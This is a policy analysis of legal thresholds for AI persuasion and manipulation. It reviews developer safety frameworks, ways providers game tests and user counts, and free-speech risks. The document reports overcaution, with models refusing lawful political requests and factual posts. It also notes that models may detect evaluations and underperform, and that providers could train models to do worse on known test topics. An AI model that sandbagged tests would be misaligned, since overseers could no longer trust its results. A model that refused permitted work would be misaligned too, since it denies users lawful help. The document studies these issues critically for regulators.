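Defining a capability level lets a developer announce when a model may have reached it, as OpenAI did for cyberattacks. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI could not make a similar announcement about manipulation under its public framework, which sets no level for that capability.

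### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), was published in April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company still calls the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

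The procedure has four steps:

1. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations". A later version needs a new assessment only if it has become more capable in a way that could undermine the case for its safety.
2. The company compares the results with an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. The gap should ensure that no model reaches the critical level unnoticed between two assessments. The alert threshold can draw on expert judgement as well as test results.
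3. If a model reaches the alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company prepares a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards. If the company finds the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the plan may instead move the alert threshold.
4. If a model reaches the critical level, the company has to add safeguards such as monitoring or user verification. It also writes a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve this before release. The framework recommends extra protection against theft of the model as well.

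The company applies a safety margin when it decides whether a model has reached the critical level. If it can't rule this out, it treats the model as if it has and adds safeguards. Uncertainty therefore counts against release, which is sensible when the tests are new. The company doesn't publish the size of the margin.

A developer can have good reasons to move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, even though doing so sounds suspicious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a warning that came well before the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks by solving 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges, and the company concluded that it was still below the critical level. The report describes no harder second test for manipulation that could similarly show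 whether a model is below the critical level.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover weapons and the risk of a model escaping human control, but not manipulation. A model that could tip a local referendum might therefore not reach any level.

### The result for Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation on 610 people in the UK, in an experiment similar to the larger one by Akbulut and colleagues. Some participants talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques, and the rest read flashcards.

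On most measures of belief and behaviour, Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the flashcards. It was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company reported that the results did not come near the alert threshold, so the model had not reached the critical level either. These results date from November 2025 and do not show how well newer Gemini models manipulate people.

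The report gives the wording of the critical level, but no figure for the alert threshold. A reader can see how the model performed and still not know how much worse the result would have had to be. The results are also odds ratios, which are easy to misread:

$$OR = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of people who change their belief after talking to the model, and $p_0$ is the share who do so after reading the flashcards. If 20 percent of the flashcard readers change their belief, an odds ratio of 2 means 33 percent of the chatbot users do. If only 2 percent of the readers change theirs, the same ratio means just under 4 percent of the chatbot users do. Under a legal threshold set in odds ratios, a gain of 13 percentage points would count the same as a gain of 2, so the law should use the shares themselves.

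The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A total of 421 participants talked to a chatbot. If 30 percent of people changed their belief after talking to the older model, even a test with 421 people for each model would reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more. This supports the complaint by Kowal and colleagues that the error bars were too wide to rule out an increase.

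Outside testers also sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy, and reported a low rate of overtly harmful answers. This seems to conflict with the model's poor result in the attempt test by Kowal and colleagues, but the testers probably used different prompts and a different definition of harm.

### Other developers

Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and xAI must also define tiers for manipulation because they signed the safety chapter of the EU code, which Meta has not signed. The public may see only summaries of these four companies' frameworks.

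*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored providers' safety frameworks on all kinds of risk. The median score for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes turning test results into decisions, was 17 percent. Even a framework that combined every provider's best practices would have scored only 39 percent. Some commitments had also weakened over time without clear justification.

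Developers who want to rewrite their frameworks for the EU can start from a template, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer, so it is not evidence of any company's policy, but it does show how precisely a tier can be defined. In one draft, a model reaches a tier for cyberattacks when it can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

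People can dispute the eight-hour figure, but they can also test a model against it. An equivalent test for opinion-shaping might be whether a model shifts people's opinions more than the median professional canvasser does in a text conversation of the same length on the same topics.

### Whether these lines could become law

A provider must be able to tell whether its system meets a legal threshold, and someone else must be able to check the answer. The thresholds that AI developers set for themselves do poorly on both requirements.

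| Line | Number published | Comparison | Could an outsider repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels of 2023 | None for the levels, though 95 percent marked superhuman performance in one test | Human writers and earlier models | Partly, since the forum is public and OpenAI released the payment game |
| OpenAI's current framework | None | None | There is no specified test |
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | None | People who read flashcards, and the previous Gemini model | The experiment, but not the decision based on it |

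Outsiders who repeat Google DeepMind's experiment can measure how far a model shifts beliefs, but without knowing the company's threshold, they can't tell whether the model has reached it.

Vague wording causes less trouble inside a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and makes the decision itself. In court, a provider and a regulator could argue indefinitely about whether a model changes beliefs "substantially". The structure of Google DeepMind's method would suit a law better than its wording would. A law could set an alert threshold that leads to closer testing and a higher threshold that requires safeguards, with a published number for each. It could also adopt the rule that a provider must act as if its model has reached a threshold unless it can rule that out.

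A test result means little without a fixed comparison, such as a neutral chat or a human persuader, both of which stay roughly the same from year to year. Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy and useful for spotting sudden jumps, but the predecessor changes with each new model.

Some developers also consider their competitors' models. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, since holding back its own model may achieve little, but it would be dangerous as a legal rule. If five developers take turns releasing a model slightly more persuasive than the best one on the market, each can truthfully argue that it has added very little risk, even though the models on the market become much more persuasive overall.

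### How small gains add up

The same thing can happen within one company if it compares each model only with the one before. Suppose the first version of a model shifts opinion by 6 points compared with a neutral chat, and each new version adds 2 points. The developer tests about 390 people per group, enough to detect a 5-point difference four times out of five.

| Version | Effect compared with a neutral chat | Gain over the previous version | Gain over version 1 |
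|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | – | – |
| 2 | 8 points | 2 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 10 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 5 | 14 points | 2 points | 8 points |
| 6 | 16 points | 2 points | 10 points |

A 2-point gain will be statistically significant only about one time in five. So after most releases, the developer can honestly report no significant gain over the previous model, even as the effect rises from 6 points to 16. Comparing version 4 with version 1 would reveal the increase more than nine times out of ten. A fixed threshold of 12 points would cover version 4 no matter how small its gain over version 3 was.

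OpenAI's results depend heavily on what its models are compared with. In the side-by-side test of political messages, o1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o, which suggests no progress. But when models were compared with Reddit users, the 2022 version of ChatGPT ranked in the 38th percentile, o1-mini in the 77th and o1 in the high 80s, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. The two tests used different tasks, but only the Reddit comparison had a fixed human baseline, which was needed to show how much the models had improved in two years.

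Larger samples would help, but a provider could still miss gains of half a point. A more reliable method is to include an old model in every new experiment, with the same topics and the same kind of participants. This needs one extra group of volunteers. The law would have to require the provider to keep a working copy of the old model, since companies often retire older models.

Google DeepMind already uses part of this solution to decide when to test. Its framework compares a new version with the last one that was fully assessed, even if the company has released others in between. Small gains therefore add up until they are large enough to require a new assessment. A law could use the same rule to decide when a provider has to test again, and a fixed threshold to decide what the result means.

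## How providers can stay below the line, and what makes it harder

A fixed threshold tells a provider exactly what number to stay below. Some ways of staying below it are welcome, as when a company removes a bulk-messaging tool and its service becomes less able to mobilize people. Others change only what the regulator sees. They exploit four parts of a trigger:

| Part of the trigger | How a provider can exploit it | Main remedy | Cost of the remedy |
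|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Describe a public service as a business tool, or leave out a listed function | Define coverage by what people can do with the service | More harmless services under review |
| Count | Split a service, count users in a favourable way, or grow just after a reporting date | Add up related services and check figures against independent records | Long disputes over which services are related |
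| Test | Choose easy topics, weak instructions, a strong control group or the best of several results | Tests held by the regulator, on random topics, with every result reported | Money and expert staff |
| Timing | Change the model, its instructions or its tools after the review | A new review after each material change | Slower updates |

### Why French companies seem to stop at 49 employees

The most detailed evidence on how companies respond to a size limit comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found an unusually large number of companies just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They concluded that some productive companies chose to stay small. By their estimate,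 the rules acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labour and cost France 3.4 percent of GDP.

Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) pointed out in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* that such studies mainly used tax returns, in which companies declare their own size. When they rebuilt each company's size from social security records, the peak at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that declared too few employees rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent near the threshold. The likelihood of leaving out exactly one employee jumped among companies with 50, the likelihood of leaving out exactly two jumped among those with 51, and so on. Random errors are unlikely to put so many companies at exactly 49.

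Misreporting carried almost no risk, because the declared size generally didn't affect a company's tax and officials didn't check it. It also seems to have helped companies avoid the duties. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25 to 60 percent at a declared size of 50, but not at a true size of 50. Askenazy and colleagues therefore suspect that the rules did less economic damage than Garicano and colleagues estimated, since many companies kept growing without taking on the duties.

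If AI services clustered just below a user threshold, it would be unclear to a regulator, as in the French case, whether providers were holding back growth or miscounting users. The French solution was to use records that companies keep for another purpose and have reason to keep accurate. For an AI service, these could include invoices, server logs and app-store downloads.

### Changing the description or the functions

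A company could stay outside China's filing system by offering a message-writing assistant only to businesses, even if those businesses used it to write to millions of people. Another company might remove its group chat and add a button that opens one in a partner's app. No provider is widely known to have avoided Chinese filing in either way, but outsiders would struggle to spot one that had, because the CAC publishes only the services that have filed.

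A single function can determine whether a service is covered. WhatsApp combines private messaging with Channels, which lets users send updates to a broad audience. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026), WhatsApp came under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act because Channels had reached 45 million users in the EU. A chatbot provider could keep such a function small, or leave it to a partner, while the private part of the service grew.

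A definition based on what users can do with a service is harder to avoid than a list of functions. It might cover any service that lets a user send AI-written text to people who haven't asked for it, directly or through a connected product. This would include the button that opens a partner's app, but also an ordinary email program with a writing assistant, so a regulator would need a quick way to exempt such products.

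A provider can fall below a threshold by changing its service. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. In March 2024 Meta asked the European Commission to reconsider its designation of Facebook Marketplace. Meta had taken measures against businesses selling to consumers there. The Commission found that the number of business users had fallen below 10,000 in 2024 and lifted the designation, according to a press release carried by Cyprus News Agency.

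This is the clearest documented case of a company moving a service below a line, and Meta did it openly. Gatekeeper duties exist largely to protect business users, so they are arguably less necessary for a marketplace with fewer business users. A regulator still has to make sure the change lasts, for instance through a binding commitment like the gasoline terminal's cap.

### Splitting services and choosing when to count

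In its 2023 notification under the DMA, Apple told the Commission that its App Store was five separate services, one each for phones, tablets, computers, watches and televisions, and that only the iPhone store met the thresholds. It made a similar argument about its web browser, Safari. The European Commission (2023) rejected both arguments because people used each product for the same purpose on every device. It also noted that the DMA lets it designate a company that splits a service by contractual, commercial, technical or other means to get round the thresholds.

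The General Court (2026) upheld the decision on the App Store in July. It ruled that the Commission may consider every relevant factor that shows that several services are one, partly to prevent circumvention. But it held that companies need legal certainty, so the Commission must set the boundaries of a service by the same criteria companies use to count their users. The court did not find that Apple had split its stores to escape the law.

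Adding up the users of services with the same purpose would suit AI companions. Suppose a company runs four companion apps with different characters, each with 90,000 monthly users. No app alone reaches China's threshold of 100,000 for a further assessment, but together they have up to 360,000 users.

The purpose test works less well when one model runs a homework tutor, a news app and a canvassing tool, because the same political slant could run through all three despite their different purposes. A trigger for services could therefore add up users by purpose, and a trigger for models could add them up by model. Either rule will lead to disputes about what to count together. Apple's dispute took three years from notification to judgment, although the company had to comply from March 2024.

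The messaging app Telegram shows how a user count can become hard to check. It declared 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, just below the Digital Services Act's threshold, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion* (2024). In its next report, Telegram gave no number, stating only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". Officials regarded the missing figure as a breach of the law and suspected that the true number was above the threshold, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*.

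The European Commission could investigate Telegram's user count and designate the platform based on its own findings, according to 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site. In its answer to a 2024 parliamentary question, the Commission confirmed that it had not designated Telegram. Suspicion alone doesn't prove that the count was false, but the case shows why a law should require an exact figure and let the regulator use its own estimate if a provider gives none.

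Some providers near the line end up above it. Roblox declared 46.6 million EU users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, and Reddit declared 57.2 million (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Commission designated both in August 2026.

Averaging also lets a service with a short burst of users stay below the line. Suppose a campaign chatbot has 60 million users in each of the two months before an election and none in the other four months of the reporting period. Its six-month average is 20 million, far below 45 million. A provider can also report a low average and then grow quickly, knowing that the next report is months away. A trigger based on the busiest month, with a duty to notify the regulator as soon as a service passes the line, would address both problems. It would also catch harmless services with a seasonal peak, such as a chatbot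 that helps with tax returns.

The EU's compute threshold allows a different kind of undercount, because a developer could stop training just below $10^{25}$ operations and then improve the model with software that picks the most persuasive of several replies. There is no well-known case of a developer doing this to avoid the EU's duties. Intent would be hard to prove, since a developer could also choose a smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

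### Choosing the test and the result

A provider that designs its own persuasion test can substantially lower the score. In the experiments described earlier, scores varied almost fourfold with the choice of topic and about threefold with the choice of control group. The provider can also repeat the test and report only the result it likes.

AI developers have already had this option on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

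Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much chance alone could help. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome. The test with identical copies is still persuasive, because any difference between the scores must come from chance.

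On a leaderboard, companies want a high score. Under a persuasion trigger they would want a low one, but the arithmetic is the same. If one test has probability $p$ of giving a result below the threshold, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent tests does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose the threshold is 5 points and a system's true effect is 6. With 600 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a single experiment gives a result below 5 about one time in four. A provider that runs five experiments and reports only the lowest result will come in below the threshold three times in four.

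Adding the statistical uncertainty to each result, as suggested earlier for small samples, would reduce this to about 2 percent. But a system with a true effect of only 3 points would then go to review about seven times in ten. The margin also doesn't help if the provider has chosen an easy topic, because that lowers every result.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three. A law could similarly require providers to register each persuasion experiment before it starts and report every one. The European Commission's code of practice already commits signatories to reporting all test results relevant to understanding a model's risks. But without advance registration, the regulator may not know that an unreported experiment took place.

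Choosing test topics at random prevents a provider from picking an easy one, but it makes the result depend partly on chance. If a system's effect varies between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points, a test on one random topic could easily be 4 points too high or too low. The average over 20 topics would typically be off by about 0.9. The test therefore needs many topics, which makes it more complicated to run.

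Providers may also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the gains on other tasks were limited. If a provider knew the list of political topics, it could train a model to argue badly on those topics and well on everything else. The regulator should therefore keep some topics secret until the test and replace them afterwards.

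Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The European Commission's code counts it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and underperforms.

If the regulator ran the tests, it could set the topics, instructions and control group, and a provider could no longer hide a bad result. This is probably the most effective remedy for selective testing, but it requires expert staff, which few regulators have. It would be cheaper for the regulator to assign an outside evaluator and charge the provider. Under the code, the provider appoints the evaluator, who may hope to be hired again.

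### Changing the system after the review

A provider can pass a review with one system and sell another. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model ranked on Chatbot Arena was the same as the version available to the public. Even a small difference can matter, because instructions alone changed how persuasive the models were in the British study, and a provider can rewrite instructions in minutes.

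The EU code requires each model report to include the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's case for the model's safety would fail. A regulator can compare these with the system on sale, although the exemption for "similarly safe" models weakens this protection.

A full persuasion experiment can take months, and providers may update a service every week, so running one after every update would be impractical. A law could instead list the changes that always require a new review, such as access to users' contacts, memory of earlier conversations, or training on successful persuasion. For other changes, a quick automated test could show whether a full experiment is needed. The code takes a similar approach during development, with lighter tests at points the provider sets in advance.

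The regulator can also test the live service without warning. Suppose a provider uses a more persuasive version only in the six weeks before an election. Four checks on random days of the year would have about a 39 percent chance of catching it. The regulator would do better to hold most of the checks close to elections, when a provider has most to gain from a change.

### Joining indicators with "or"

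A provider can avoid a trigger that requires several conditions at once by failing to meet just one. Facebook Marketplace could fall outside the DMA's presumption without losing end users, because the presumption also required 10,000 business users. If any one indicator is enough to trigger the law, the provider has to stay below all of them.

In the earlier example, 50 of the market's 10,000 services could sway or mobilize many people. Suppose each of three indicators catches 60 percent of those 50 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, independently of the other two.

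| Trigger | Dangerous services found | Harmless services flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 30 | About 500 |
| Any of three indicators | About 47 | About 1,400 |

The second trigger finds 17 more dangerous services but also causes about 900 more needless reviews. That may be acceptable if the first review is short, but not if it requires a large experiment.

How much harder it is to stay below the line when a law combines several indicators depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Registered users, monthly users and business users may all come from the same company database, so one dishonest count could keep all three low. A combination of user numbers, a list of functions and a persuasion test held by the regulator would be much harder to manipulate.

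### A power to call in any system

No list of indicators will cover every future product, so some laws let officials subject a system to oversight even if it falls below the thresholds. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission must designate a company that misses a threshold if an investigation shows that it still fits the law's general description of a gatekeeper. After such an investigation, the Commission designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iPadOS, its tablet operating system, in April 2024. The EU's AI Act includes a comparable power for AI models, and Chinese officials can issue a written notice requiring an assessment.

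This power closes gaps because it makes avoidance less rewarding. A company may split its product or limit its growth if that guarantees an exemption, but it has much less reason to if the regulator can review the product anyway. The power also covers systems that the law's drafters did not foresee, such as the companion app described earlier that gradually draws 300,000 users towards one party.

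Letting officials review services below the thresholds makes the law less predictable. A developer below every threshold can't tell whether it will face a review, and may have to delay a launch or explain the uncertainty to investors. Officials may also treat two similar services differently because they happened to notice only one. And they could abuse this power when a service carries political speech.

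Lawmakers can reduce this uncertainty without giving up the power. They could require the regulator to publish the criteria, give written reasons and meet a deadline, and they could let the provider appeal. The duties should apply only from the date of the decision, so that a company doesn't break the law by failing to predict it. These safeguards take time, though. The iPadOS investigation lasted almost eight months, which would be too long for a campaign tool released shortly before an election. A faster call-in could require only a short test and leave any heavier duties to a full decision.

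The power to release a service that meets the thresholds is also useful. Apple's messaging service iMessage met the DMA's thresholds, but Apple argued that it was not an important gateway for businesses. After an investigation of about five months, the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate it. If a regulator can release harmless services, lawmakers can set lower thresholds and rely less often on the power to call systems in.

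## Keeping review from becoming control of lawful speech

The power to call in any system lets officials choose whom to examine, and some of the systems they choose will belong to their critics. Even without that power, a trigger based on influence raises a problem that a trigger for dangerous chemicals doesn't, because persuading people and getting them to act together is what parties, unions, newspapers and residents' groups do in a free country. A state that reviews the capacity to do this gains leverage over all of them, even if it never bans any speech.

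A review can restrict lawful speech through delay alone. Suppose an opposition party wants to start using a canvassing chatbot ten weeks before an election. If the review takes 45 working days, the limit in China's 2017 rules for news services, the party can use the chatbot for only one week before the vote. The same delay would harm the government less, because it has ministers and press offices to speak for it.

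Providers may also censor themselves to avoid trouble. In a report on AI and free expression led by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), the legal scholar Ge Chen describes this as a feature of China's system. Its terms are vague, officials enforce them selectively, and providers have little access to independent oversight or rights-based challenges, so it is safer for them to filter too much than too little.

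### Judging influence without judging views

Supporters of review can reply that a rule may base review on scale, concealment and manipulation, regardless of the views expressed. Noise laws work this way. In 1989 the US Supreme Court let New York City control the sound equipment at a concert stage in Central Park because the city aimed to limit the volume, whatever the music.

The reply works well for scale, since nobody has to read a message to count its recipients. It also works for most concealment, because whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine, or whether one operator runs 1,000 accounts, is a question of fact. A rule can require an account to disclose that it is automated without naming its owner, which protects people who have good reason to campaign anonymously.

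Persuasion tests are harder to keep neutral, because someone has to choose the topics. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured how far the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Communist Party talking points. The figure was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The result is useful, but the US government chose which Chinese positions to count, and the Chinese government could test American models for agreement with US positions in the same way.

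A test of persuasive effect has the advantage that the tester doesn't have to decide which opinion is correct. Having the model argue both sides of randomly drawn topics leaves little room for political preference. But someone still has to write the list of topics, and they could leave out the subjects on which the government is weakest.

The separation is weakest for manipulation. Google DeepMind's automated judge looked for false urgency, among other cues, and a judge can't call a warning about immigration or the climate falsely urgent without a view on how urgent the problem is. Using software as the judge doesn't remove this difficulty, because the result could depend on which model is used. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found significant differences in values even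 among American models.

A regulator can check an automated judge for bias by giving it pairs of messages that use the same technique for opposite causes. A judge that flags 20 percent of the messages for closing a border but 8 percent of the matching messages for opening it isn't fit for legal use. Even a judge that passes is better used to guide a review than to decide who must undergo one.

### What Chinese models refuse to do

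China is the hard case for the reply because its trigger doesn't depend on viewpoint, so a forum falls under the rules whether its users praise the government or attack it. But the review itself examines content, and Chinese models are very reluctant to help with politics.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the English-language requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in an invented place. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with the same petition in China.

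The models refused more often when a request involved organizing other people, even in support of the government. They refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilize government supporters, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express support. This resembles the pattern that King and colleagues found among human censors. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that only criticized the government, even though three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilizing 95 percent of the time when asked to classify it. This may be because developers lean towards refusal, since allowing too much harms them more than refusing too much.

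Factual statements can meet the same resistance. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factual statements critical of China, such as one about the mass detention of Uyghurs.

| Model | Wrote the post, uncontroversial facts | Wrote the post, facts critical of China |
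|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 95% | 77% |

Models also slant their answers. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) tested four Chinese models with the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and analysed the answers about Taiwan separately. On the ten most sensitive topics, content about China or official Chinese positions displaced much of the answer 24 percent of the time in English and 59 percent in Mandarin. When asked how Australia sees the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The percentages are rough because the study asked each question only once per language and relied on another AI model for the scoring.

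### How much comes from the review

The strongest evidence that regulation matters comes from the CAC, China's internet regulator, which reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content during a 2025 enforcement campaign (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that a company filing a model must submit at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. They also found sample test questions, apparently written by a standards committee under the CAC, that treat promoting democracy in Taiwan as a risk to national unity. Several Chinese models restrict their answers to some of these questions even in English.

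Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least of the four. But a university developed it, which may explain the difference just as well, and Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

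Some of the slant can arise without a regulator's involvement. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found text matching Chinese state-coordinated media in 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a widely available training dataset. They then trained an American model, Llama 2, further on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 examples, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, which has never undergone Chinese review, also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English.

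Companies under the same rules also behave very differently, as the results for GLM and DeepSeek show. Some of the restriction happens outside the model. The company behind Kimi K3 used a filter to block 55 of the 200 requests critical of China before the model could answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on China-sensitive topics, while a copy hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. American models also refused more of Liu and colleagues' requests about China (22.9 percent) than about a foreign democracy (none).

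The review probably accounts for a good part of the refusals and less of the slant, but nobody can put a percentage on either without comparing the same model before and after its filing. The evidence suggests that the harm comes mainly from the content standard and from the need to satisfy it before launch.

A country that adopted only China's list of functions would still have to watch for a milder version of the problem, because the easiest way for a provider to lower a mobilization score is to make its model refuse to help with petitions and marches. A model's caution can also restrict lawful speech without any state pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 best resisted spreading propaganda in Quelle and colleagues' main test, but it fulfilled only 70 percent of the requests based on uncontroversial facts. A regulator could repeat Liu and colleagues' paired requests before and after each review, and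 treat a rise in refusals of lawful political requests as a fault in the review. It should also count evasive answers, because the Chinese models evaded 23 percent of political requests in Chinese and only 2 percent in English.

### What courts are likely to allow

The US First Amendment leaves little room for rules on political content. California's AB 2839 banned deceptive AI-made or altered content in political advertisements within 120 days of an election unless the advertisement was labeled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024, and in August 2025 permanently barred the state from enforcing it against the plaintiffs. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban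 Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reports that the court found the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* says the court saw no reason to depart from long-standing free-speech principles because of AI.

The same judge struck down a companion law that would have required platforms to remove user-reported deepfakes of candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Legal Newsline notes that this decision left the free-speech question open. A separate requirement that candidates and political committees disclose their use of AI in advertisements remained in force when the judge first blocked AB 2839.

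In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social networks could remove or rank posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis, but the majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, and that a government may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. A trigger meant to correct the political slant of chatbots would conflict with that reasoning. Whether a chatbot's own answers count as speech is less settled. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about the companion app Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do.

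Two rulings by a federal appeals court in 2024 bear more directly on a duty to test and report. The court found that California probably could not require online businesses to assess whether a new service might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk, because this made companies judge speech for the state. It also found that the state probably could not require social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A duty to report how many people a system reaches, or how far it moves opinion on randomly chosen topics, should have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge because it requires a measurement. Requiring companies to report how manipulative a system's political messages are looks much closer to what the court rejected.

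Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives lawmakers more room to restrict expression. A restriction must be provided for by law, pursue an aim listed in the article, and be necessary in a democratic society. In *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight. It gave weight to the power of broadcasting and to campaigners' access to other media. The influence of a medium can thus help justify a restriction, at least one that applies to every political advertiser.

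Courts in both legal systems are most suspicious of rules that make speakers wait before publishing. The European Court of Human Rights can allow restraints before publication but examines them with special care, partly because news quickly loses its value. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed a film censor to operate only if it decided quickly, went to court itself to stop a film and carried the burden of proof there.

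### From notification to approval

How heavily a trigger presses on speech depends mostly on what follows it.

| Consequence | Effect on lawful speech | How to limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Small, though a register can show a government who supplies its opponents | Ask for functions and user numbers, not customers |
| Published test results | Small, but a high score may advertise the tool to campaigns | Publish results for every covered system, with the method |
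| Outside audit | High costs for small providers, and auditors may see users' political conversations | Use test accounts, and scale fees to revenue |
| Required safeguards | Modest for a cap on bulk messages, severe for an order to avoid a topic | Allow orders about functions and disclosure only |
| Prior approval | Nobody can use the system until the state agrees | Short deadlines and a quick decision by a court |

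China calls its procedure "filing", but it works as prior approval because a company can't legally offer a model to the public until the filing succeeds. A notification with a waiting period can also become prior approval if officials can extend the period.

Requiring prior approval for political tools is hard to justify on present evidence. Persuasion scores depend too much on the topic and the control group, and mobilization scores depend too much on the population, to support blocking a system during a campaign. Requiring developers to test a system and notify the regulator before release, without making them wait for a reply, would give the regulator most of the same information.

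The limits on the call-in power (published criteria, deadlines and appeal) matter whichever consequence a law chooses. A law that covers political speech also needs more specific protections:

- The reviewer should be independent of ministers, who should have no power to start, stop or see an individual review.
- Past decisions should be public too, including the reasons for exempting a system. The CAC does not publish even its full safety criteria.
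- If the reviewer misses a deadline, the provider should be free to release the system. Without this rule, officials can block a tool by doing nothing.
- A provider should be able to appeal to a court that can decide before the election in question, not eight years later as in the Springer case.
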